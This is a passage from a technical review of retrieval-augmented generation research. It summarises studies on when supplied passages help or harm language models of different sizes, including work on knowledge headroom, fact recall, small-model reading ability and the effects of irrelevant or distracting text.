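Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications*, found a clear case in fusion research. Specialists wrote 250 questions about inertial confinement fusion, in which a driver such as a laser compresses a fuel capsule until the fuel ignites. About half the questions ask for a numerical result or a symbolic derivation, and nearly all require a written answer. Three language models marked each answer out of 100 for its result, method and physics, with partial credit. The researchers tested two models closed-book, then with literature gathered by either the Universal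 Research and Scientific Agent (URSA) or Open Deep Research, two research programs.

| Model | Closed-book | With text from URSA | With text from Open Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 34.7 | 48.5 | 49.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 64.5 |

Gemma 4 gained about 14 points, while GPT-5.4's increases were too small to distinguish from chance. Headroom alone can't explain the difference. Gemma closed 21% to 23% of its headroom, and if GPT-5.4 had closed the same share, it would have gained about eight points.

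Radha and colleagues infer that retrieval helps when it fills a knowledge gap, and that GPT-5.4 already had most of the relevant information. Their other results support this. Gemma improved because it made fewer serious physics errors once it had the literature. Numerical questions were the hardest for every model, and even the leading models made serious errors in more than half of their answers to them. A fusion paper can supply an equation, but the model still has to choose the right one, apply it under the right assumptions and do the calculation. GPT-5.4's average stayed stable, but the model could have improved on some questions and done worse on others, since Radha and colleagues did not count gains and losses separately for this test. The test also covered only two models, so it shows that a strong model can gain nothing, but not how often this happens.

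In a second study, extra text lowered a strong model's scores on one benchmark but raised them on others. For *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) built CompactDS, a searchable collection of 380 billion words from sources including web pages, textbooks, academic papers and mathematics sites. They removed passages that closely resembled the test questions, then gave two Llama models the ten best matches for each question.

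| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B, closed-book (%) | With passages (%) | Change | Llama 3.3 70B, closed-book (%) | With passages (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 39.8 | 53.1 | +13.3 | 57.8 | 65.4 | +7.6 |
| MATH | 46.9 | 55.9 | +9.0 | 72.3 | 77.0 | +4.7 |
| GPQA physics | 26.7 | 29.4 | +2.7 | 64.2 | 62.0 | −2.2 |
| GPQA biology | 47.4 | 47.4 | 0.0 | 78.2 | 73.1 | −5.1 |
| GPQA chemistry | 25.7 | 29.0 | +3.3 | 50.8 | 45.4 | −5.4 |

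On MMLU-Pro and MATH, both models gained and the weaker one gained more, which is consistent with the headroom formula. On GPQA, the 8-billion-parameter model gained in two subjects, while the 70-billion-parameter model scored lower in all three.

The break-even condition shows how the same passages could have produced both results. In chemistry, passages help the smaller model if g/l is above 0.35 and help the larger one only if it is above 1.03. Any ratio between those values would raise the smaller model's score and lower the larger one's. The passages could have lowered the larger model's score without misleading it more often, because it had about twice as many correct answers to lose.

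The figures fit this reading but don't prove it, because Lyu and colleagues don't report how many answers each model gained and lost. GPQA has only 448 questions, so chance could account for some of the drops. The smaller model's closed-book scores in physics and chemistry are also close to the 25% expected from guessing, so many of its "known" questions were lucky guesses. Lyu and colleagues instead suggest that the larger model's better step-by-step reasoning had already raised its closed-book score so far that retrieval had little to add. That would explain a gain of zero better than it would explain a loss.

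Strong models can also gain on GPQA. QwQ 32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, rose from 58.1% to 63.1% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, when Lyu and colleagues gave it passages from the same collection. It also gained 2.2 points on a set of mathematics problems where it had already scored 91.0%. A model with a high closed-book score can still improve if some passages help with the questions it gets wrong and it ignores the rest.

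Better passages can also make up for a model's much smaller size. Lyu and colleagues took 100 retrieved passages for each question and picked the three that most increased the 8-billion-parameter model's probability of giving the correct answer. With those three, it averaged 71.2% across MMLU, MMLU-Pro and AGI Eval (a set of questions from entrance exams such as the SAT), slightly above the 70.1% that the 70-billion-parameter model scored closed-book. No working system could choose passages this way, since the method requires the answer key, but the result shows that the smaller model could have corrected many more of its errors with text the search had already found.

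### Why the middle of the range often gains most

As models grow, they miss fewer questions without passages and get better at using the passages they are given. The gain depends on the share of questions a model misses multiplied by the share of those that passages correct, so it can be largest for mid-sized models. Suppose three models, from smallest to largest, answer 1%, 50% and 90% of questions correctly without passages. If good passages correct 2%, 80% and 95% of their wrong answers and never turn a right answer wrong, the gains are about 2, 40 and 9.5 percentage points.

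Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SePer*, report this pattern. They define the usefulness of a passage as the change in the probability that the model gives the correct answer:

usefulness = P(correct answer | passage) − P(correct answer)

To estimate each probability, they have the model answer the question ten times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and add up the probabilities of the groups that match the answer key. The headroom limit also applies to a single question. If a model already answers it correctly every time, a passage containing the answer has a usefulness of zero at best, because the probability can't exceed 1.

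The measure also detects help that is too weak to change the model's most common answer. In one of their examples, the model was asked whether the Laleli Mosque and the Esma Sultan Mansion in Istanbul are in the same neighbourhood. The correct answer is "no", but without a passage the model answered "yes" all ten times. It answered "no" three times when given only a passage about the mansion, and seven times when given passages about both buildings. A test that marked only the most common answer would show no benefit from the mansion passage alone.

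Dai and colleagues found that retrieved passages generally helped models of all sizes, and that medium-sized models gained most. They suggest this is because medium-sized models know less than larger ones and absorb supplied text better than smaller ones. Which models count as medium-sized depends on the task and the models compared. In the public-health table, gains peaked at 4 billion parameters. In ListQA, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters gained more than both the smaller Ministral and Claude Opus 4.6.

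### Scaling laws that point in opposite directions

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experimental results, that predicts how a model's performance changes with its size or the amount of training. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, fitted one to the benefit of retrieval. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text (a token is a word or part of a word). They then let the models draw on searchable collections of different sizes, supplying the five best passages for each question. Their formula is

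L = A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β) + L₀ − C·N^(−δ)·(D/10N)^(−ζ)·log(1 + ηR)

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the searchable collection, all in billions. L is the loss on the correct answer, which falls as the model assigns that answer a higher probability. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. The first three terms describe the model without retrieval, and the term after the minus sign is the benefit of retrieval.

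Two exponents determine who benefits. If δ is positive, smaller models benefit more. If ζ is positive, models with less training for their size benefit more. Both were positive on seven of the nine benchmarks. For Natural Questions, δ is 0.604, so doubling the number of parameters reduces the benefit by about a third if the amount of training per parameter stays the same. A ζ of 0.258 means that ten times as much training per parameter reduces it by 45%. (The benefit also levels off early as the collection grows. Typically, 91% of the largest improvement was there once the collection had one token for each of the model's parameters.)

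This agrees with the headroom account. But when Singh and colleagues fitted the same formula to error rates, both exponents were negative on all six multiple-choice benchmarks that gave stable results, meaning that larger models and models with more training gained more in accuracy. On the harder half of ARC, a set of school science questions, ten times as much training per parameter reduces the benefit by 31% in the fit for loss but makes it more than six times as large in the fit for error rates.

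The two measures disagree because a correct answer can become far more probable without becoming the model's top choice. If a passage raises its probability from 0.1% to 1% in a small model, the loss falls by 2.3, but the model still chooses another answer. If a passage raises it from 30% to 45% in a larger model, the loss falls by only 0.4, but the correct answer may now be more probable than a wrong option at 40%. Singh and colleagues traced the reversal to this dependence on the other options' probabilities. It appeared when they compared the correct answer's probability with those of the alternatives, even before they counted which option was chosen.

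The accuracy result need not conflict with the gains in the public-health and CompactDS comparisons, which mostly favour smaller models. All of Singh and colleagues' models were small by current standards, and many probably resembled the smallest nanochat, with plenty of room to improve but little ability to do so. On Natural Questions and SimpleQA, the share of exact-match errors barely changed, so they could not fit the formula for accuracy. Among such small models, a larger model gains more because it reads better. This trend must eventually end, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.

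### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

In the headroom formula, k counts only what a model can recall, which may be less than it has stored. Passages could therefore still help models that have stored nearly every fact in their training text.

Singh and colleagues compared searching text that a model had trained on with searching text it had not seen, using models with 728 million parameters or more. The familiar text provided 72% to 92% of the benefit of unseen text, measured by the probability of the correct answer. The advantage of unseen text mostly disappeared as training per parameter increased.

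Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested storage and recall separately. They asked 13 models ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, eight times per question. To test storage, they gave the model the Wikipedia text that precedes the answer and asked it to continue the text or to answer a question about what came next. They counted the fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task. To test recall, they asked four questions without the text, two in the direction in which Wikipedia states the fact and two in reverse. They counted the fact as recalled only if the model was right more than half the time on all four.

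In one of their examples, a model may correctly say that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail to name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig there.

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but when they had to answer without first generating intermediate reasoning, they could not recall 25% to 33% of them. Rare facts were the main difficulty. The best models had stored almost as many rare facts as popular ones, but their recall of rare facts was often more than 25 percentage points lower. Reversed questions were also harder than direct ones, except when the model only had to recognise the answer among four options.

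A model can therefore store a fact but fail to answer a question about it until it is given a passage. This helps explain why strong models still benefit from text they have trained on, particularly about obscure subjects. The storage test by Calderon and colleagues resembles an open-book prompt with an insufficient passage. The text averaged 116 words and was about the right subject, and it was often enough for models to recall the fact even though it did not contain the answer. Calderon and colleagues did not test passages that state the answer.

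The figures probably exaggerate how often a model would fail on an ordinary benchmark question. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as recalled only if it passed all four, so some of the gap between the storage and recall rates comes from the definitions. Wikipedia is also among the texts developers are most likely to train on, so the storage rate for specialised or private documents would be lower.

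Reasoning before answering recovers some of the answers that a passage would supply. When Calderon and colleagues let models reason first, the models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not produce directly, with the largest improvements on rare facts and reversed questions. Reasoning therefore raises a model's closed-book score and leaves it less room to improve, so the same passage will appear to help it less than if it had answered at once.

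## Can very small models use a correct passage?

Very small models have the most to gain from supplied text because they know the least, but researchers disagree about whether they can use it. Pandey (2026) concludes in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* that models of up to 7 billion parameters mostly cannot, even when the passage contains the answer. Other studies found that some of the same models answered 70% to 90% of questions correctly from a passage. The results probably conflict mostly because the studies differed in what they counted as a gold passage.

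### A test in which gold passages barely helped

Pandey took 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two Wikipedia pages. The reference text was a sample of about 2% of English Wikipedia, cut into 500,000 passages of 100 words. For 756 of the 1,000 questions, a passage in the sample contained a listed answer and was used as the gold passage. In another condition, the models received passages that a search system retrieved from the same sample.

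One closed-book run separated each model's known questions from its unknown ones. The scoring was strict exact match.

| Model | Known questions | Kept with gold (%) | Kept with retrieved (%) | Unknown questions | Gained with gold (%) | Gained with retrieved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 360M | 11 | 0 | 0 | 745 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 86 | 43.0 | 36.0 | 670 | 10.0 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 125 | 54.4 | 46.4 | 631 | 12.8 | 6.2 |
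| Qwen2.5 7B | 166 | 58.4 | 48.8 | 590 | 14.6 | 8.0 |

(Apart from the 11, the question counts are inferred from the percentages. They reproduce exactly the paper's total of 2,588 wrong answers with gold passages.)

With gold passages, the 7B model gained 86 answers and lost 69 on the 756 questions in the table, a net gain of 2.2 points. With retrieved passages, it had a net loss of 5.0 points. Pandey reports a net gain of 4.2 points and a net loss of about 3 because those figures apply the table's rates to the 18.5% of all 1,000 questions that the model knew. The model knew 22% of the 756 questions in the table.

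The loss with retrieved passages is weak evidence about reading ability, because most of those passages lacked the answer. The search system's first five results included a passage with a listed answer for only 28% of Natural Questions items and 21% of HotpotQA items.

Pandey used a program to sort the wrong answers that models gave when they had gold passages. The largest category was text with no meaningful overlap with the passage, which made up all of the 360M model's errors and 61% to 73% of the others'. Asked which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, the 3B model described Jutland as a body of water. Refusals made up 24% of the 7B model's errors, 20% of the 1.5B model's and 7% of the 3B model's. Some answers named the wrong thing from the passage, such as Liam Neeson as the director of *Schindler's List*. Another 7% to 8% of the answers marked wrong were correct or partly correct but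 worded differently from the answer key.

The standard prompt included an instruction to answer from the context. To test whether this wording caused the losses, Pandey tried two other prompts with the 3B model on 200 questions. The model scored 19.5% closed-book, 12.0% with the standard prompt, 12.5% with a prompt that allowed it to ignore unhelpful text, and 9.0% when the passages came with no instruction to use them. All these runs used retrieved passages, so they don't show whether a different prompt would have improved the results with gold passages.

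### The same models did much better elsewhere

*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to repeating the gold-passage test. It also used Natural Questions and tested models including the 1.5B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5, but it supplied the paragraph that human annotators marked as containing the answer. Li and colleagues tested all three Qwen sizes on open-ended questions about the day's news, with the source article in the prompt.

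| Reference text | Qwen2.5 1.5B (%) | Qwen2.5 3B (%) | Qwen2.5 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-word passage containing the answer string | 13.8 | 19.7 | 24.2 |
| Paragraph marked by annotators | 70.1 | not tested | 76.2 |
| Source news article | 85.5 | 86.9 | 89.6 |

The first row combines known and unknown questions from Pandey's experiment, so that all three rows give overall accuracy.

Memory can't account for the high scores. The 1.5B model answered only 7% of the news questions correctly without the article. When Hagström and colleagues replaced the answer in the Natural Questions paragraph with a different one, the same model gave the replacement 62.8% of the time, which it could only have done by reading the paragraph.

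### What could explain the gap

A passage can contain the words of an answer without answering the question. For example, many Wikipedia articles mention Denmark but not Jutland. A random 2% of Wikipedia's articles has only about a 2% chance of including the page that originally came with a given Natural Questions item. Other pages may also answer the question, but a match for 76% of all the questions is suspiciously high. Gu and colleagues found matches for only 74% of Natural Questions items in nanochat's far larger training text, and some of those were coincidental.

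The search results also suggest that many of the gold passages were coincidental matches. The best search system found a passage with a listed answer in its first 20 results for 38% of the Natural Questions items and 31% of the HotpotQA items. For more than half of the 756 questions, no passage containing the answer string ranked in the top 20 out of 500,000. A passage that really answered the question would usually have resembled it closely enough to rank higher.

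Pandey acknowledges that some gold passages may mention the answer only incidentally, but did not check whether the passages answered the questions. Removing the lowest-scoring 15% of passages changed accuracy by at most one point, but if half the passages mentioned the answer only incidentally, most of those would have remained.

A rough calculation suggests that coincidental matches could explain most of the gap. Suppose the 7B model correctly answers 76% of its unknown questions when the passage gives enough information to answer them, and none otherwise. Its score of about 21% on unknown questions, under scoring that allowed for differences in wording, would then mean that about 28% of the gold passages gave enough information. That share is low but believable for such a small sample of Wikipedia.

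Coincidental matches would also change how the errors should be interpreted. The 3B model replied that it could not determine from the context who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*. If the passage mentioned Andrew Lloyd Webber in connection with another show, that was the right response to the prompt. Pandey also concludes that any added text, whatever its quality, harms models below 7B, because the losses with gold and retrieved passages did not differ significantly. But we would expect similar losses if many of the gold passages were in effect irrelevant. Even BERT lost only about one in nine of its known answers with gold passages.

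The model's failures are not mainly due to HotpotQA questions needing more than one passage. In Pandey's separate results for the two datasets, the 7B model with gold passages correctly answered 16.9% of the unknown HotpotQA questions but only 12.5% of the unknown Natural Questions items, for which one good passage should be enough.

Strict scoring explains a little more. It rejected "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which was selected as the capital in 1908" because the key said only "Canberra". Accepting such answers raised the 7B model's score on unknown questions from 14.6% to the 21% used above. Hagström and colleagues scored much more leniently, checking only whether the first word or word fragment of the output appeared anywhere in the listed answer. However, the news test also used strict scoring, and the 1.5B model still scored 85.5%.

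Pandey tested the four models in the table only in compressed form, with each parameter stored in 4 bits. The only check on compression used a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, at 16 bits per parameter. On 200 Natural Questions items, it scored 24.0% closed-book and 16.5% to 17.5% with retrieved passages. Poor passages can therefore harm an uncompressed model too, but the 8B model was not tested with gold passages, so the effect of compression on the gold-passage scores is unknown.

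Pandey also didn't repeat the closed-book run that identified the known questions. Some of the correct answers in that run were probably lucky, and the model might have missed them on a second attempt even without a passage. Counting them as known exaggerates the losses, but it can't explain why the models gained so few answers.

### Training small models to read

Small models can also improve with training designed for reading. *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes two models from the French company PleIAs, with 350 million and about 1 billion parameters. The company trained them further on 3.1 million examples, each containing a question, up to ten excerpts and a worked answer that quoted its sources. In half the examples, it shuffled the excerpts so that the models would not learn to rely on the first one. In about 5%, it substituted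 an unrelated question to teach the models to refuse.

On HotpotQA, with ten sources per question, most of them irrelevant, both models scored about as well as general-purpose models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The 350M model also gave at least partly correct answers to 407 of the 864 questions that both Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B failed. These are the developer's own results. A Gemma model judged the answers, and other Gemma models had helped write the training examples. The two small models also handle missing information badly. When asked who Magnus Carlsen's wife is and given sources that never mention her, they tend to recount his career.

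Training can make a very small model more faithful to its sources but less accurate. Subramanian, Gungor and Elango (2026), in *Models for minimalist RAG*, trained the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on 2.2 million examples, rewarding it for answers whose wording resembled the reference answer. They gave it five retrieved passages per question and had an LLM judge score the answers from 0 to 1. Faithfulness to the passages rose from the original model's 0.639 to 0.681, but correctness fell from 0.636 to 0.541. With ten passages, correctness dropped further, to 0.431.

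The benefit also depends on what the model has already learned. Hagström and colleagues trained Qwen models on a mixture of relevant, irrelevant, contradictory and missing passages. The 1.5B base model, not trained to follow instructions, improved from 44.0% to 66.1% on the annotated Natural Questions paragraphs, but a better prompt alone brought it to 63.9%. The version that already followed instructions fell from 70.1% to 51.0% after the same training. The base model apparently did poorly at first largely because it didn't understand the task, and the extra training seems to have damaged that understanding in the other model.

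### Is there a minimum size?

Pandey suggests that supplied text is useless to models with fewer than about 1 billion parameters. Li and colleagues put the cutoff for good reading at 3 to 4 billion. Neither figure is a valid general limit.

The higher cutoff depends on the question format. On questions about the news articles, three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters scored 55% to 59% when the questions were multiple-choice and 70% to 75% when they were open-ended. The models could often state the answer but had trouble picking it from a list. Subramanian and colleagues likewise found that several models of around a billion parameters repeated the answer options or ignored the required format, so some scored zero on a fact-checking test. Qwen2.5 1.5B, which is well below the supposed cutoff in size, scored 90.6% even on the multiple-choice news questions.

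Results for models below a billion parameters vary too widely for size alone to explain them. SmolLM2 360M answered no questions correctly with Pandey's gold passages, and the smallest nanochat (561 million parameters) did almost as badly with its own gold passages. Yet Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 70.9% on the open-ended news questions, and the smaller PleIAs model was competitive with models more than ten times its size. The tests differ, but they show that some models of about half a billion parameters can find a stated answer in a text. How developers train a model matters at least as much as its size.

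An ordinary instruction-following model with 1.5 billion parameters can usually find a short answer in a suitable passage, but larger models are more reliable. On the annotated Natural Questions paragraphs, the 1.5B model scores 70.1%, Qwen2.5 32B scores 81.4% and GPT-4.1 scores 84.2%. Harder reading tasks, such as collecting the complete lists that ListQA requires, need more capable models.

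## When does irrelevant text make a model lose a correct answer?

Irrelevant text usually has little effect on the average accuracy of large recent models, but it still makes them lose some correct answers and gain others. They lose more when the text resembles a relevant passage or when they answer without reasoning first. Small models generally lose more than large ones.

### Stable averages, changing answers

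BERT showed this pattern in 2020, and much larger models show it too, even when the added text is meaningless. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed 10,000 tokens of random letter strings, such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa", before questions from four benchmarks. They tested eight models with reasoning switched off or set as low as possible. Each model answered every question 20 times closed-book and 20 times with meaningless text, twice for each of ten texts.

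The repeated attempts show how the text changed the probability of a correct answer to each question, which is also how Dai and colleagues measured the usefulness of a passage. Call this change Δᵢ for question i, so that a negative value means the text did harm. Averaging Δᵢ over all N questions gives the ordinary change in accuracy, in which improvements and declines cancel out. Zhang and colleagues therefore use two further measures. Instability is the average size of the change, whatever its direction:

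instability = (1/N) · Σ |Δᵢ|

Worst-tail degradation is the average decline among the 10% of questions that the text harmed most:

worst-tail degradation = −(1/m) · Σ Δᵢ, summed over the m = N/10 questions with the lowest Δᵢ

Suppose the text lowers the probability of a correct answer from 90% to 40% on a tenth of the questions, raises it from 10% to 60% on another tenth, and has no effect on the rest. Average accuracy stays the same, but instability is 10% and worst-tail degradation is 50%.

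Instability also makes it possible to estimate gains and losses separately. The change in accuracy is gains minus losses, and instability is gains plus losses, so

gained = (instability + change) / 2

lost = (instability − change) / 2

A 50-percentage-point fall in the probability of a correct answer counts here as half a lost answer. The table applies these formulas to six of the 32 model-benchmark combinations.

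| Model and benchmark | Closed-book (%) | Change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | 57.2 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 | 11.1 | 2.6 |
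| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, SimpleQA | 41.8 | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 | 0.5 | 6.4 |

(The last two columns are approximate, because Zhang and colleagues subtracted an allowance for chance from both of their measures.)

Irrelevant text changed GPT-5.5's average accuracy by at most 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks. GPT-4.1's average on MMLU-Pro did not change, but with the text it lost about two correct answers per hundred questions and gained two others. The models in the table lost from about 1% (GPT-5.5) to 15% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) of the answers they had right closed-book.

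Across all 32 combinations, instability ranged from 0.8% to 13.6% and worst-tail degradation from 3.3% to 53.2%. The lowest figures come from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test on which these models had few correct answers to lose. The most improved tenth of questions and the most harmed tenth together accounted for 88.3% of the total change.

GPT-5.4 lost a correct answer on a question about which team came second in Group C of the 2018–19 Champions League. It correctly answered Liverpool when given only the question, but answered Napoli when also given the random letters. It gained a correct answer on a question about which of several vowels lacks a vertical axis of symmetry. It chose Z, which is not a vowel, when given only the question, and correctly chose E when also given the random letters.

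The kind of error depends on the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues had a language model classify GPT-5.4's errors on the questions whose accuracy changed by more than 20 points. On MMLU-Pro, 62% of the errors that appeared when the text was added were calculation mistakes, and on SimpleQA, 96% were factual errors.

### Which answers are at risk

The questions one model loses are a poor guide to which questions another will lose. On both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Random error can't explain this lack of correlation. When Zhang and colleagues split each model's MMLU-Pro attempts into halves, the changes in the two halves had correlations of 0.60 to 0.87. They calculate that a true correlation of 0.30 between models would still have appeared as at least 0.22 despite random error.

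Ambiguous wording didn't predict the changes either. Results tended to change more on questions the model answered correctly only some of the time, but the correlation was modest (0.21), and this uncertainty didn't predict whether the text would help or harm.

For a single model, different kinds of irrelevant text affect some of the same questions. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-5.4 with random tokens, random web pages, and conversations in which the model answered other benchmark questions. The correlation between the effects of two kinds of text averaged 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA. The conversations caused the most instability, perhaps because they most resembled the task.

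Even ten tokens of meaningless text changed some answers. For GPT-5.4, worst-tail degradation kept rising as the text grew to 10,000 tokens, while for GPT-5.5 it levelled off after 100 tokens. Longer text also affected different questions than shorter text did. GPT-5.4's changes with 10 tokens correlated fairly well with its changes with 100 (0.59), but hardly at all with its changes with 10,000 (0.08).

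Reasoning before answering prevents many of the losses. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low sharply reduced both measures, but raising it from medium to high did not reduce worst-tail degradation further. At high effort, the model made almost no new calculation errors but sometimes still solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. GPT-4.1 has no built-in reasoning mode, but a prompt to think step by step cut its worst-tail degradation from 19.7% to 6.4% on MMLU-Pro and, less steeply, from 11.8% to 7.6% on SimpleQA. Working through a calculation gives a model a chance to catch errors, but writing more does not necessarily help it recall a forgotten fact.

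A more accurate model can be less stable. The instruction-following version of Gemma 4 12B scored 78.5% on MMLU, compared with 58.5% for the base version, but its worst-tail degradation was also higher, at 40.7% compared with 24.5%.

### Passages that look relevant

Unlike random letters, a distractor often suggests an answer. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added irrelevant information to school arithmetic problems, and accuracy fell dramatically. It recovered somewhat when the prompt included an instruction to ignore irrelevant information, or when the model solved each problem several times and the most common answer was used. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled version in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* and found that irrelevant information affected both the choice of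 steps and the arithmetic within them. Training on problems with strong distractors made models more robust, even on kinds of problem not covered in training.

Some passages are much more misleading than others. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, score a passage by giving it to a model with a question it does not answer. The prompt tells the model to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage lacks the answer. For a question q and an irrelevant passage p, the score is

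distracting effect = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

A score near 1 means the model almost always answers when it should decline. A model that ignores the passage and answers correctly from memory also gets a high score, so Amiraz and colleagues mainly use the measure to compare passages for the same question.

They collected candidates in two ways. The first was to search Wikipedia and discard every passage that stated or implied the answer. They also tried a modified search for text close to the question but far from its answer. Search systems of this kind represent each text as a vector (a list of numbers), so they subtracted the answer's vector from the question's before searching. The second way was to have Claude 3.5 Sonnet write misleading passages of four types:

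- a passage on a closely related topic
- a hypothetical situation in which the answer would be different
- a wrong answer that the passage says is false
- a wrong answer that the passage presents as uncertain

Ordinary search with results reranked by a second model produced the most distracting passages on average, but for about 48% of questions another method found a more distracting one. Passages from the modified search and the related-topic passages were among the least distracting.

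Amiraz and colleagues then tested whether distractors lower accuracy when the prompt also contains the right passage. They called a distractor weak if it scored below 0.2 and hard if it scored above 0.8, and averaged the results over both orders of the two passages. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions for six of their seven models.

| Model | Gold passage only (%) | With weak distractor (%) | With hard distractor (%) | Cost of hard distractor (points) |
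|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 80.9 | 75.5 | 69.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.4 | 80.4 | 73.7 | 8.7 |
| Falcon3 7B | 84.1 | 81.5 | 73.3 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6 | 80.1 | 73.9 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 | 5.9 |

One question asks which film has the song "On the Road Again". The gold passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*. The hard distractor describes it as a misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Given both passages, Falcon3 3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*, even though the distractor mentioned that title only as a mistaken answer.

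A stronger search system returns fewer irrelevant passages, but the ones it does return may mislead the model more. The irrelevant passages that a search system ranked highest were also the most distracting, and after reranking, those near the top were even more distracting. A passage that a search system mistakes for a relevant one is likely to mislead the language model too.

Distracting-effect scores agreed closely across models, unlike the effects of meaningless text. Amiraz and colleagues measured how strongly a passage leads a model to answer, and a plausible wrong answer is likely to have this effect on most models. Random letters don't suggest any particular answer, so their effect depends more on the details of each model.

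The table above starts from accuracy with the gold passage, so it does not show how many answers the model could give without any text but lost when text was added. A training experiment offers better evidence that distractors suppress parametric knowledge. Amiraz and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 800 Natural Questions items with highly distracting passages, then tested it on TriviaQA. When none of the passages in the prompt was relevant, accuracy rose from 39.8% to 68.9%. The passages did not supply the answers, and 800 unrelated questions could hardly have taught the model so many facts. It must already have stored many of the answers it failed to give before training.

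### Did random documents ever help?

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) concluded in *The Power of Noise* that some irrelevant text improves accuracy. They gave four models a gold passage from Natural Questions together with either distractors or random Wikipedia passages. With the gold passage next to the question, adding a single distractor lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 56.4% to 42.8%. Adding 14 random passages instead raised accuracy slightly, to 58.6%.

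The study's headline improvement of up to 35% is relative. It comes from a test with four retrieved passages, where adding 15 random ones raised Llama 2's accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%. Reddit posts and strings of random words also helped. Cuconasu and colleagues speculated that the extra text kept the model from concentrating its attention too narrowly. In their results, the benefit depended on the model and the layout. When the gold passage came first, 14 random passages cut Llama 2's accuracy to 35.3%.

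*Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG* (2024) soon reported the opposite. Adding irrelevant passages made a Mistral model's answers less accurate, however similar the passages were to the question, at every level of similarity the paper tested. The paper also found no clear relationship between similarity and harm, which seems to conflict with the later finding that high-ranking distractors are worse. But its comparison was coarser, because it grouped passages into broad bands of similarity and did not score how misleading each one was.

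In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) reproduced the original result and traced most of it to the prompt and the limit on answer length. The original prompt told the model to answer in at most five tokens and to reply "NO-RES" if no document contained the answer. The software also cut off every answer after 15 tokens. Mazuryk and colleagues removed both instructions, raised the cutoff to 100 tokens and used each model's own conversation format.

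| Model | Original prompt, gold only (%) | With 14 random passages (%) | Revised prompt, gold only (%) | With 14 random passages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon3 7B | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

With the revised prompt, the random passages lowered every model's accuracy by between 0.2 and 2.6 points. Llama 3's apparent gain of 53 points with the original prompt came from malformed answers. When it had only the gold passage, 73.6% of its outputs contained placeholder text, such as a blank line followed by part of the instruction. Adding random passages made such outputs less common, so accuracy rose even though the passages didn't help the model find the answer.

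A second revised prompt allowed the model to say it was unsure. With this prompt, random passages raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 76.1% to 78.4% but lowered that of the other four models by between 0.5 and 5 points. Random text may therefore still help in particular set-ups, as it helped Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on GPQA, but it doesn't reliably improve accuracy. The finding about distractors has held up better. Mazuryk and colleagues reproduced it with the original prompt, and Amiraz and colleagues found the same kind of harm in newer models.

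### The cost of length alone

Adding passages also makes the prompt longer, which can lower accuracy by itself. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of length from that of distraction by putting filler between the information needed to solve each problem and the question.

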